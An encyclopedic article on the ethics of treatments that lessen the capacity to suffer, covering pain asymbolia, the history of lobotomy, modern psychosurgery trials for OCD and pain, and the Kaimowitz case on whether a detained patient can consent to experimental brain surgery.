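# Medical ethics of interventions that remove the capacity to suffer

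## What does it mean to remove the capacity to suffer?

Most medical treatment targets the cause of a patient's distress, as when a surgeon sets a fracture or an antibiotic clears an infection. Some treatments instead change the person who feels the distress. Psychosurgery destroys or disconnects brain tissue to change emotion, thought or behaviour. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends current into a chosen brain region through implanted electrodes. Some drugs, including common antidepressants, can cause emotional blunting, which makes feelings less intense, usually pleasant ones as well as unpleasant ones. In palliative sedation, doctors give drugs that reduce a patient's consciousness near the end of life, when nothing else brings relief.

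Removing the capacity to suffer raises questions that ordinary pain relief mostly does not. If a patient stops being distressed because she can no longer feel distress, it is not obvious that she is better off, or who had the right to decide. Suffering here means distress that a person minds having, whether it comes from pain, illness, fear, grief or loss of meaning. The capacity to suffer is the lasting ability to feel such distress, as opposed to any one episode of it. A headache tablet ends an episode, whereas an operation on the frontal lobes may change how the patient reacts to every bad thing that happens afterwards.

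### Pain and suffering

The physician Eric Cassell searched the medical and social-science literature for an account of suffering and found the word mostly in the phrase "pain and suffering". *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (Cassell, 1982) distinguishes the two using the case of a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. She had severe pain, but she also suffered because the hand she sculpted with had grown weak, because treatment had changed her body and face, and because every remission raised a hope that she expected the next relapse to crush. She would describe other features of her illness as painful or upsetting but not as sources of suffering, so others could only learn which ones made her suffer by asking her.

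Cassell defined suffering as "severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person". On this view, a person includes a past, social roles, relationships and an expected future as well as a body, which explains why pain and suffering can vary separately. Patients with kidney stones may writhe and still say that they are not suffering, because they know what the pain is. One woman controlled her leg pain with small doses of codeine while she thought it was sciatica, but needed much more once she learned that it came from spreading cancer. Cassell attributed the increase to what the pain meant to her, though a growing tumour could also have raised the dose she needed. Patients with terminal cancer provide more convincing evidence that meaning affects suffering. Once a doctor has shown them that drugs can control their pain, they will often put up with the same pain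 and skip the drugs to avoid the side effects.

*What We Mean When We Talk About Suffering* (2019) criticises the definition as obscure and proposes two necessary conditions instead: a loss of the sense of self and a negative feeling. If suffering requires a negative feeling, then a drug that removes the feeling ends the suffering, even when the loss remains. For Cassell, however, sadness and rage are only the outward expression of an injury to the person, so a doctor who takes away the sadness may leave the injury in place.

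In 1968 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurophysiologist Kenneth Casey proposed that pain has three dimensions, which Melzack later listed as sensory-discriminative, motivational-affective and cognitive-evaluative. The sensory dimension covers the pain's location, timing and strength. The affective dimension is its unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop. The cognitive dimension consists of attention, memory and expectation. Textbooks of the time instead described a single pathway from pain receptors in the skin to a pain centre in the brain, and treated unpleasantness as a later reaction.

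Casey (1969), in *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain*, described two systems that carry pain signals. Fast, orderly fibres carry information about place and timing to the thalamus and cortex. A slower, older system feeds the limbic structures, which are involved in emotion and drive and produce the urge to escape. Signals from the higher brain can alter transmission in both systems. Casey used this to explain Pavlov's finding that dogs stopped reacting to a painful stimulus on one limb when food followed it, though the same stimulus on another limb still hurt them. Casey also pointed to lobotomy patients who could feel that a pinprick was sharp and locate it but lacked the usual aversion to it.

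Melzack and Casey separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Cassell treats the unpleasantness as part of pain and separates pain from what it threatens. Distress that a person minds having includes both the unpleasantness and the threat, and treatments can act on either.

### Feeling pain without minding it

If unpleasantness is a separate part of pain, it should be possible to lose it and keep the rest. Most philosophers have thought this happens in pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews case reports in which patients smile or laugh when an examiner pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body for more. One patient told doctors in the 1930s, "I feel it indeed; it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother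 me."

*Asymbolia for Pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) examined six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded into the side of the brain. None reacted normally to pinpricks, heat or hard pressure, and some were remarkably cheerful about it. The researchers also gave three of them an electric shock of rising strength. On average, the three first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects, a difference the researchers judged insignificant. But the range between first calling the shock painful and finding it intolerable was more than 600% greater than in the controls. Three patients are too few to establish that the pain thresholds were equal, but the difference in endurance is harder to attribute to chance.

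Nikola Grahek's 2007 book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* brought pain asymbolia to philosophers' attention. Grahek thought that people with the condition have pain without painfulness. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) describes how, in his view, normal pain combines a sensory signal with an emotional one, and damage to the insula keeps the two from joining. The patient still feels something recognisable as pain, but it is no longer unpleasant and no longer motivates them to act.

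In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*, Colin Klein (2015) argues that asymbolic patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, rather than a component of pain. He thinks pain is a command from the body to protect some part of it. The patient receives the command but is like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop!" and assumes he is shouting at somebody else. Klein's best evidence is that the indifference extends well beyond pain. Case reports describe patients unmoved by loud noises and oncoming trucks, and Berthier's six patients showed little concern at threatened punches or at needles brought near their eyes. A threatened punch is not a pain, so a missing component of pain cannot explain their indifference to it. Klein and Duval themselves set out a reply on Grahek's behalf, which is that regions with different functions lie side by side in the brain, so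 one lesion may have damaged two of them.

The disagreement matters for any treatment that aims to relieve distress by changing the person who feels it. Grahek's view implies that a treatment could, at least in principle, remove the unpleasantness and leave the rest of the person unchanged. On Klein's view, people mind pain because they care about their bodies, so a treatment would have to stop them caring. In *Imperativism*, Klein describes a similar indifference after an opiate injection before surgery, not only to the pain but also to the operation and the long rehabilitation ahead. Klein and Duval admit that it is hard to introspect accurately on powerful opiates, so this is suggestive at most.

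Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolic patients are in pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 report said repeatedly that the pinprick did not hurt, even as it drew blood. Many others had trouble understanding speech, so their answers to a question like "Did that hurt?" are hard to trust. The International Association for the Study of Pain's definition would also exclude these experiences, because it requires pain to be unpleasant. Yet Casey (2023), in *The Introduction and Current Status of the Multidimensional Model of Pain Neurobiology*, quotes that definition and still accepts that rare patients show a nearly complete separation of sensation from affect. A patient who never reports pain may have a different condition, and a few misclassified cases do not discredit the convincing ones, though there are few of those.

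Studies of healthy volunteers provide cleaner evidence. Rainville and colleagues (1997), in *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex*, used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing how intense it felt. Rainville describes the method in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*. Volunteers held a hand in hot water for a minute. The team adjusted the water between 45 and 47.5 degrees Celsius until each person rated the pain between 40 and 60 out of 100, and used water at 35 degrees as the comparison. Under hypnosis, the volunteers were told either that the burning would be surprisingly agreeable and that a sense of comfort would sweep through the body, or the reverse. Meanwhile, a scanner measured blood flow in the brain.

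When hypnotic suggestions targeted the unpleasantness of pain, ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, but ratings of intensity did not. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a limbic region of the frontal lobe, rose and fell with the unpleasantness. The primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and its location, showed no significant change. When Hofbauer and colleagues (2001), in *Cortical Representation of the Sensory Dimension of Pain*, targeted intensity, activity changed in the somatosensory cortex instead. Unpleasantness changed along with intensity in that experiment, according to Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*. So reducing the intensity of pain also reduces its unpleasantness, but unpleasantness can be reduced without changing the intensity.

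Rainville picked the eight people scanned in 1997 from a larger group because suggestion changed their unpleasantness ratings a lot and their intensity ratings hardly at all. The two ratings were therefore likely to differ in the scanner, and the new finding was that different brain regions tracked them. This finding should be treated with some caution, because Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific Results of Experimental Studies on the Control of Acute Pain*, still list the anterior cingulate and the insula only as potential candidates for the affective side of pain. The volunteers also had little reason to fear what the pain meant, since it came from a basin of water and would be over in a minute. Hypnosis changed the unpleasantness of an episode but did not address suffering of the kind the sculptor had.

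### Four things a helper can do

"Relieving suffering" can therefore describe quite different acts. Suppose Cassell's patient with the painful leg comes back to the hospital after learning that she has cancer.

Her doctors could remove the cause. Radiotherapy might shrink the tumour. And since part of her distress comes from what she believes about the pain, they might work on the belief too, by showing her how well they can control it. (They might get the same calm by telling her that it was sciatica after all. That would also remove a cause of distress, by deceiving her.)

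Doctors could relieve a patient's episode of pain without treating her tumour. A larger dose of an opioid gets her through the night and wears off by the next day. If her sister dies that week, she will grieve as she would have before the dose.

Doctors could lower a patient's capacity to suffer with an operation or a daily drug that leaves the sensation of pain in her leg but makes her indifferent to it. She may then also be less troubled by her sister's death, and by a new lump that ought to send her back to the doctor.

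They could also suppress only the signs of distress. A drug that paralyses her muscles will stop her grimacing and crying out but won't reduce her pain. No doctor would call that relief, but milder versions are common. Cassell observed that people with chronic pain learn to keep it to themselves because others lose interest.

These can look alike from the outside. A quiet patient may be comfortable, indifferent or paralysed. Signs can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Pain Behavior Without Pain Sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people whose epileptic seizures made them behave as if in pain although they reported none. Asking the patient, as Cassell recommended, will usually reveal when only the signs of suffering have been suppressed. It helps less when the capacity to suffer has been lowered, because a patient who no longer minds things will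 sincerely say that she is fine. A question about last night's pain will not detect her lowered capacity, which shows in how she responds to the next misfortune.

No sharp line separates relieving an episode of suffering from lowering the capacity to suffer. Klein's injection seems to have done both for a few hours. For most treatments, it is more useful to ask how much of a person's emotional life they affect, and for how long.

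### Who may agree to it

Cassell (1999) points out in *Diagnosing Suffering* that two patients with the same symptoms will suffer differently, because they have different fears and the symptoms mean different things to them. A doctor cannot tell from a chart how much a patient values relief or what she would give up for it, which is one reason the decision is normally hers.

Informed consent is agreement to treatment by someone who is competent, adequately informed and free from coercion. A man who signs a consent form while still confused from an anaesthetic is not competent. The sculptor was not adequately informed, because she did not know how badly radiation would disfigure her breast. A woman who accepts an operation because her husband will otherwise throw her out is being coerced.

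Competence depends on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a treatment choice. This ability varies with the choice, so a man with mild dementia may be able to decide about a painkiller but not about brain surgery. Decision-making capacity has little in common with the capacity to suffer, since a newborn baby can suffer but cannot consent to anything.

When a patient lacks decision-making capacity, someone else has to choose. Under substituted judgement, that person tries to choose as the patient would have. A daughter might refuse heavy sedation for her father because he always said he wanted to be awake at the end. Under the best-interests standard, the person tries to choose what is best for the patient overall. This is the only standard available for an infant in pain, who has never had views about treatment. Legal systems mix the two. In England and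 Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the test for adults but requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past wishes. Patients can settle some of this beforehand with an advance directive. For example, a woman with early dementia might state in writing that she refuses sedating drugs if she later becomes agitated.

Treatments also differ in how easily they can be reversed if patients change their minds. A patient who regrets taking a drug can usually stop, but brain tissue destroyed by a lesion cannot be restored.

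| Intervention | Reversibility | Breadth of effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosurgery | None for the lesion itself | From fairly narrow to a change in the whole personality, depending on the site and size of the cut | Permanent |
| DBS | High for the stimulation, which doctors can adjust or switch off; lower for any injury from the implantation | Depends on the target and the settings; can include mood, drive and impulse control | Usually as long as the current runs |
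| Drugs that dull emotion | Usually high, though stopping can bring withdrawal symptoms | Often pleasant and unpleasant feelings alike | Usually as long as the patient takes them |
| Palliative sedation | Possible in principle, by lowering the dose | Partial when light; all or nearly all experience when deep | From hours to the rest of the patient's life |

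## What did brain surgery do to suffering, and what did it cost?

From the mid-1930s to the late 1950s, surgeons cut into the frontal lobes of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients. Many became calmer and worried less, but many also lost initiative and depth of feeling. Doctors still disagree about whether a better operation could have calmed patients without those losses.

### What the surgeons cut

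The frontal lobes exchange signals with the rest of the brain through white matter, bundles of nerve fibres beneath the cortex. Some of these fibres lead to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz thought that in illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe paranoia, a few persistent thoughts dominated the patient's mind. *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* describes his proposal to weaken these thoughts by cutting the fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus.

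At a London meeting in 1935, Moniz heard the Yale physiologists John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen describe two chimpanzees that grew agitated when they failed at a task and got no food. After the researchers removed the front of the frontal lobes, the animals stopped getting frustrated but did slightly worse on the tests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Psychosurgery, Medical and Historical Aspects of*. Moniz began operating on people within months, though accounts differ on how much the chimpanzee results influenced him.

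Moniz's surgical colleague, Almeida Lima, drilled two holes in the skull, each three centimetres from the midline, and injected alcohol to destroy the white matter below. The pair soon replaced the alcohol with a leucotome, a rod with a wire loop, and used it to cut six cores of white matter in each hemisphere. Moniz assessed the first 20 patients himself and reported that 35% recovered completely, 35% improved mildly and 30% did not improve (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*). *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* notes that Moniz called the operation "always safe" in a 1937 paper that listed no adverse events.

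Walter Freeman, a neurologist, and James Watts, a neurosurgeon, brought the operation to the United States in 1936 and renamed it lobotomy. They made larger cuts, expecting these to disrupt more of the brain's processing of emotion. Watts pushed a calibrated instrument blindly towards the midline and swept it through the white matter. Their first patient, Alice Hammatt, had depression. Six days after the operation she was disoriented and agitated and had trouble with language, but her doctors counted the case as a success. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that the two men came to use "minimal" lobotomies mostly for mood disorders and "radical" ones for schizophrenia or for patients whom nothing else had helped.

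Around 1945 Freeman took up a faster method, transorbital lobotomy, from the Italian psychiatrist Amarro Fiamberti. The operator drove a sharp probe, originally an ice pick, through the roof of the eye socket and swung it back and forth to sever the fibres. The method needed no operating theatre and was sometimes used without a surgeon. It also carried a greater risk of immediate complications such as paralysis and epilepsy. Watts thought the procedure beneath the dignity of neurosurgery.

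### How many people had the operation

The United States kept no register of lobotomies, so the totals are estimates. A national commission on psychosurgery put the figure at 40,000, most of them in the decade after 1945 (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research*, 1977). *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to 60,000. Freeman alone performed or supervised more than 3,500. At the peak, between 1949 and 1952, American doctors did about 5,000 a year. Most of these doctors travelled from hospital to hospital and had no training in neurosurgery.

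More than 10,000 people in England and Wales had lobotomies between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon. Relative to population, that is close to the lower estimate for the United States. The Soviet Union banned the operation in December 1950.

Freeman and Watts at first advised reserving the operation for severe cases that resisted other treatment. But mental hospitals were overcrowded and had little else to offer, and Freeman saw it as his mission to empty their back wards. Several things then ended the practice within a few years. Reports of bad side effects accumulated. Chlorpromazine, which doctors began using in 1952, calmed agitated patients without an operation. Electroconvulsive therapy became safer once doctors gave it under general anaesthesia. González and colleagues also credit the play and film *Suddenly,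 Last Summer* and the novel *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* with turning the public against lobotomy, though the novel came out in 1962, well into the decline.

### What patients gained and lost

A survey of British patients who had the operation between 1942 and 1954 classed 13% as fully recovered and another 28% as greatly improved. A quarter had not changed, and 4% had died from the surgery. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the patients who recovered or greatly improved might have done so without surgery, although doctors usually chose people who had been ill for a long time and seemed unlikely to get better.

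*The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) lists the criteria British doctors commonly used for choosing patients: other treatments had failed, the chance of spontaneous improvement was negligible, and the patient usually still showed emotional tension or an interest in other people. The last criterion suggests that doctors thought the operation worked on emotion, so a withdrawn patient who no longer seemed to feel much had little to gain from it.

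When the surgery went well, patients typically still had some symptoms but were less tormented by them. Agitation and anxiety fell, some patients went home after years in hospital, and a few returned to responsible jobs. The losses were typically of initiative, spontaneity and emotional range, and they could affect even patients who had done well. One contemporary judgement, quoted in the Devon history, was that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". The psychiatrist Maurice Partridge followed up 300 patients and concluded that the operation worked by making their mental life less complex.

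Freeman was unusually frank about the effects of lobotomy, which he called "surgically induced childhood". He described one 29-year-old woman after the operation as a "smiling, lazy, and satisfactory patient with the personality of an oyster". She could not remember his name and kept pouring coffee from an empty pot. When her parents found her hard to manage, Freeman advised them to reward her with ice cream and punish her with smacks.

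It is hard to tell from such a case whether the patient was better off, because the people who judged the result had interests of their own. A ward with fewer screaming patients is easier to run, and the Devon hospitals recorded benefits for staff as well as for patients. Some families got back a relative they had expected to lose to an institution for life, but had to supervise an adult who no longer started anything on her own. The woman with the coffee pot had stopped showing distress and probably no longer felt much of it, but that does not mean she had recovered from her illness.

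### Lobotomy for pain

Surgeons also performed lobotomies on people whose pain no drug could control, many of whom had advanced cancer. Afterwards, these patients typically said they still had the pain but it no longer troubled them. Casey's lobotomy patients had reacted to pinpricks in the same way. The surgery left intact the pathways that carry pain signals to the brain, so the relief must have come from a change in how patients reacted to the pain.

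Cingulotomy produced a similar result with a much smaller lesion. It destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex or the fibres next to it. Activity in this region followed the unpleasantness of pain in Rainville's hypnosis experiment. The neurosurgeons Eldon Foltz and Lowell White reported in *Pain "Relief" by Frontal Cingulumotomy* (1962) that their patients, too, said the pain was still there but bothered them much less.

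The National Commission's definition of psychosurgery followed the distinction between sensation and unpleasantness. It included surgery that relieved the emotional response to persistent pain without interrupting the pain's transmission, but excluded surgery that interrupted transmission along sensory pathways. A cancer patient who had a cingulotomy for her pain had therefore undergone psychosurgery, even if she had never had a psychiatric illness.

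### Smaller lesions

Modern operations destroy far less tissue. In 1947 Ernest Spiegel and Henry Wycis introduced the stereotactic frame, which attaches to the skull and lets a surgeon guide a probe to a target by its coordinates. Besides cingulotomy, the main procedure today is capsulotomy, which cuts fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus where they pass through a narrow channel called the internal capsule. These include some of the connections Moniz targeted, but the cut is only a few millimetres wide. Surgeons can make it with a heated probe, a laser, focused ultrasound or a gamma knife, which aims nearly 200 beams of radiation at a single point.

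By the early 1970s, American surgeons were doing about 400 psychosurgical operations a year. British surgeons did 200 to 250, roughly twice the American rate per head, and Australian surgeons did about 83, roughly three times the American rate. Nobody knew how well the operations worked. Elliot Valenstein, a psychologist who reviewed the literature for the National Commission, found that 56% of the American articles mentioned no objective test. The Commission also paid two teams independent of the surgeons to examine patients.

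Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack at Boston University examined 27 people who had undergone various brain operations. Fourteen had done very well and said they would have the surgery again in similar circumstances. Another seven had improved moderately, so 21 of the 27 (78%) had benefited. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin examined 34 cingulotomy patients, 18 of them both before and after surgery. Nine of the 11 with persistent pain got complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression got at least partial relief. Results were mixed for the other 16, who had obsessive-compulsive disorder or other conditions.

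The two teams found few cognitive losses. Mirsky's patients did worse than unoperated controls on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, because they tended to stick to the old rule. Teuber's patients were worse at learning a maze by touch, a problem that usually faded. Three people had their first seizures after surgery, and one needed permanent medication.

These results were much better than most people expected from psychosurgery, but they do not show how much the lesions helped. All the patients had volunteered to take part. Mirsky's team had no measurements from before surgery and only eight controls. The Commission noted that the surgeons were unusually attentive and their patients were devoted to them, and that this relationship may have contributed a good deal to the recoveries.

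*Gamma ventral capsulotomy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Lopes, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) reported the first randomised trial of a psychiatric lesion, with a sham operation as the control. Sixteen people with severe OCD all wore a head frame and lay in the gamma knife, but only eight received radiation. For a year, neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who had received it. Patients counted as responders if their score on the Yale-Brown scale, which rates OCD symptoms from 0 to 40, fell by at least 35% and a clinician judged them much improved.

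The team first reported three responders in the treated group and none in the sham group. Baethge (2015), in *Error in Calculating Main Outcome in Gamma Ventral Capsulotomy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, challenged that calculation, and the journal later issued a *Notice of Retraction and Replacement*. The researchers had wrongly classed one patient as a responder, as The Carlat Psychiatry Podcast's *Retracted* (2020) explains. The corrected result, which Miguel, Lopes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of gamma knife capsulotomy for intractable obsessive-compulsive disorder*, report, is two responders out of eight against none out of eight, a difference that is not statistically significant. If two of the 16 patients had been going to respond whatever the doctors did, chance alone would have put both in the same group almost half the time. (Even the original three would have landed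 together one time in five.)

Average symptom scores were more encouraging, falling by 36.9% in the treated group and 7.4% in the sham group, but the p-value was 0.04988, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. González and colleagues write that the trial showed significant differences between the groups, which is true of the scores but not of the response rate. Patients also kept improving after the blinded year. Of the 12 who eventually had the real procedure, seven responded, some as much as three years later. By then everyone knew who had received radiation, so this later improvement is weaker evidence.

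Among those 12, two patients with a history of hypomania had manic episodes, one became dependent on drugs, and one developed delirium with hallucinations, which cleared up after five months. Most other evidence comes from series without a control group. *Gamma Ventral Capsulotomy in Intractable Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2018) covers 55 patients, the largest gamma knife group. Three developed brain cysts three to five years later, and one was left with lasting neurological damage. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Guided Laser Thermal Ventral Capsulotomy for Intractable Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports on nine patients who had laser lesions. For depression, the meta-analysis *ventral capsuleventral striatum deep brain stimulation versus anterior capsulotomy* pools 75 people who had capsulotomies. The older OCD results below come from *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive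 disorder*, a review by Lauro, Palmer and colleagues (2026).

| Procedure | Patients | Improvement | Loss of drive or spontaneity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulotomy for OCD, 1989–2009 | 64 | 47% responded fully and 22% partly | Less spontaneous behaviour | Lauro and colleagues |
| Capsulotomy for OCD, 1988–2000 | 25 | 48% responded | Apathy and impaired planning and self-control in 50% | Lauro and colleagues |
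| Gamma ventral capsulotomy for OCD | 55 | 56% responded | Apathy in one patient | Lauro and colleagues |
| Laser capsulotomy for OCD | 9 | 78% responded | Temporary apathy in two patients | *Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Guided Laser Thermal Ventral Capsulotomy* |
| Capsulotomy for depression | 75 | Average score fell by 46% | Reduced motivation and weight gain in 15–20% | *ventral capsuleventral striatum deep brain stimulation versus anterior capsulotomy* |

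Someone who starts at 32 on the Yale-Brown scale, a typical score for these patients, counts as a responder at 20 but may still lose hours a day to rituals. The meta-analysis on depression also concludes that capsulotomy had no significant adverse effects, but some patients had reduced motivation, which seems a significant harm for people who sought treatment for depression.

Focused ultrasound makes a lesion without opening the skull, but *High-intensity focused ultrasound (HIFU) and low-intensity focused ultrasound (LIFU) as neurosurgical approaches* found only three psychiatric trials of it, one with four patients. OR Manager (2025) describes a ten-year follow-up in which people with OCD kept their gains and reported better decision-making and emotional control. The researchers attributed these results partly to behavioural therapy and medication adjustments.

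### Did the relief depend on the loss?

De Salles, Frias and Moll blame the harm of the lobotomy era on bad practice: surgeons operated for poorly defined reasons, neglected basic hygiene and often did not obtain proper consent. They consider the old fears largely out of date because modern surgeons can make very precise lesions. De Salles is a neurosurgeon and also co-wrote the review by Miguel and colleagues. But the neurologist Kenneth Heilman told the Commission in 1976 that removing brain tissue always produces some defect in behaviour. Applied to lobotomy, this suggests that patients worried less because they felt less, so no surgeon could have relieved their worry without dulling their emotions.

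If crude technique caused the apathy, smaller and better-placed lesions should bring the same relief with less apathy, but if the relief was itself a loss of feeling, relief and apathy should shrink together. Gamma knife capsulotomy comes close to testing this, because surgeons changed the dose and target over the years. At the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, an early group received high doses of radiation, often at three points on each side. Five of nine patients developed severe swelling in the frontal lobes, with symptoms such as apathy, fatigue and loss of initiative, and three did not recover from these symptoms. In a later Karolinska group, five of nine responded, and those who had received higher doses or repeated treatment were more likely to become apathetic or disinhibited. The American team that treated the 55 patients used somewhat less radiation at one or two points. Its response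 rate was about the same, at 56%, but only one patient became apathetic.

Location seems to matter more than size. The American team began with one lesion on each side, in the middle of the capsule, and only one of the first 15 patients responded. Thirteen of them then had another lesion just below the first, and three years later seven had responded. *Gamma knife capsulotomy for intractable OCD* mapped the lesions of 26 patients and found no link between total lesion volume and improvement. All 26 had small lesions of a similar kind, so this is little evidence about cuts the size of Freeman's, but it is evidence against the idea that patients improve in proportion to how many of their frontal connections they lose.

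Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Radiofrequency Lesioning for Movement and Psychiatric Disorders*, a surgical team reports that its first capsulotomy, a large lesion, freed a man completely from OCD but left him apathetic. The team then moved its target. Lauro and colleagues conclude from brain scans that capsulotomy "appears to blunt extreme negative affect", and they describe reduced spontaneity as a drawback of cingulotomy. Miguel and colleagues report personality tests on 14 gamma knife patients before surgery and a year later. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel fear, worry and sadness, fell in the patients who responded to surgery and stayed the same in those who did not. The patients who got relief therefore seem to have lost some of their capacity to suffer.

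But the same responders scored higher on extraversion, which is hard to reconcile with the emotional flatness of lobotomy patients. Neuroticism questionnaires include questions about how much people worry, so someone who no longer spends the day afraid of contamination will score lower however the fear went away. A successful course of behavioural therapy might well have the same effect.

Crude technique therefore probably explains most of the apathy that lobotomy caused. Surgeons who make smaller, better-placed cuts have kept a useful amount of the relief and avoided most of the damage to initiative. However, relief from OCD may differ from the relief lobotomy offered, because a patient whose obsessions fade has lost a cause of distress, while Freeman's patients often kept their delusions and stopped caring about them.

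Pain is the harder case. When a patient says that her pain is still there but no longer bothers her, her relief consists of not minding it, so even a more precise lesion could not provide the relief without the indifference. Precision might confine the indifference to her pain, so that she would still mind a death in the family. The results from the nine pain patients who did well in Teuber's study and from the other cingulotomy series cannot show whether that happened. The researchers tested intelligence, memory, attention and movement, and the encyclopedia entry on psychosurgery warns that such tests may miss subtle emotional losses, so a patient could pass them all and still grieve less than she used to.

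Surgeons first tried DBS for OCD in 1999. It was attractive partly because doctors can turn it down if a patient becomes indifferent. Heilman told the Commission that his colleagues in the International Neuropsychological Society were almost evenly split on whether surgery that makes emotions less intense could ever be acceptable for psychiatric patients.

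## Who can consent to surgery on the brain?

People offered psychosurgery may be badly placed to decide about it. Some live in institutions run by the people proposing the operation, and their illness may affect how they weigh its risks. In the best-known legal ruling on the problem, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three judges of a Michigan trial court ruled that a man detained in a mental hospital could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery, even though he had signed a consent form.

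### The plan to operate on John Doe

In 1972 two doctors, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression" at the Lafayette Clinic, a state psychiatric hospital. Their subjects would be 24 men whom Michigan was holding as "criminal sexual psychopaths", a legal category that let the state detain sex offenders in hospital without trying them. Some of the men would have surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and anger. Others would take cyproterone acetate, a drug that blocks male hormones. The study was meant to test whether either treatment could control aggression in men living in institutions, and the state legislature paid for it.

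They found only one suitable candidate for surgery, whom the court called John Doe. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse at the hospital where he was then a patient. In 1955, when he was 18, a county court committed him without a trial, and he spent the next 17 years in Ionia State Hospital.

Under the form that Doe signed in October 1972, surgeons would put fine wires into his brain to record its electrical activity, then pass weak currents through them to see whether the currents could trigger violence or sexual urges. They would destroy any small abnormal area they found and might cut out a larger one. Doe accepted the risks of infection, bleeding, paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and death. The form did not mention that the operation might dull his emotions, an effect the judges later counted among its main harms. The form stated that years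 of treatment had failed to control his outbursts of rage, but *Psychosurgery*, an account by Slovenko, a law professor who took part in the events, reports that Doe had shown no violent outbursts in all his time in confinement.

Doe's parents also signed the form, though they later testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes. Rodin set up two three-person committees. One approved the science, and the other, made up of Slovenko, a Catholic priest and an accountant, approved Doe's consent. Rodin had also described the project to Vernon Mark, a neurosurgeon and one of the country's leading advocates of psychosurgery. Mark told him that nobody had the right to treat attacks of rage by making lesions in a healthy brain.

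The surgeons planned to insert the electrodes in mid-January 1973. Early that month a legal services lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard about the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press* and went to court on Doe's behalf without having spoken to him. The state's director of mental health cancelled the study because of the bad publicity. In March the judges held that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and they ordered his release after a psychiatrist testified that he posed little danger. They still decided the question of consent, because the state could have restarted the study.

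On 12 January, while waiting in the clinic for the operation, Doe told Slovenko that he would want it even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. He called the surgery "a step in obtaining my release", though he did not think it would win his release by itself. Once the judges had ordered his release, he withdrew his consent. According to Slovenko, Doe said that nobody had pressured him, but that he had agreed in order to seem cooperative and improve his chances of getting out.

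The judges cited this reversal as a sign that confinement had affected his consent. It is good evidence, but Doe also said that he had since read articles and a book about psychosurgery and now understood the risks better. He got his freedom and the information at about the same time, and either could have changed his mind.

### Why the judges rejected his consent

The judges relied on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for experiments on people that an American tribunal set out in 1947 when it convicted Nazi doctors. They drew from it the requirement that consent be competent, knowing and voluntary. They added that courts should scrutinise consent more closely for a dangerous, intrusive and experimental procedure than for the removal of an appendix.

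On competence, the judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to understand the operation. But they thought that years in an institution weaken a person's ability to decide, because the staff make nearly every decision for him. Doe testified that it had been extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted.

Witnesses agreed that scientists understood little about how the amygdala and the structures around it affect behaviour, and none could promise that surgery would make a violent man safe to release. The judges concluded that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible" because nobody had the knowledge it required.

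Their argument on voluntariness was the most concrete. A man detained indefinitely wants most of all to get out, and the people asking for his consent may control whether he does. They also control small privileges, and Doe described how much it had come to matter whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. The clinic's side replied that detained patients could evidently refuse, since 13 other men at Ionia had written to say that they did not want the surgery. The judges rejected this argument because there was no sign that anyone had tried to persuade those 13 men.

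A parent or guardian could not consent on a patient's behalf either. The judges said only that a guardian cannot agree to something the patient could not legally agree to himself. Without such a rule, researchers could have used patients who lacked decision-making capacity for experiments that were prohibited on those who had it.

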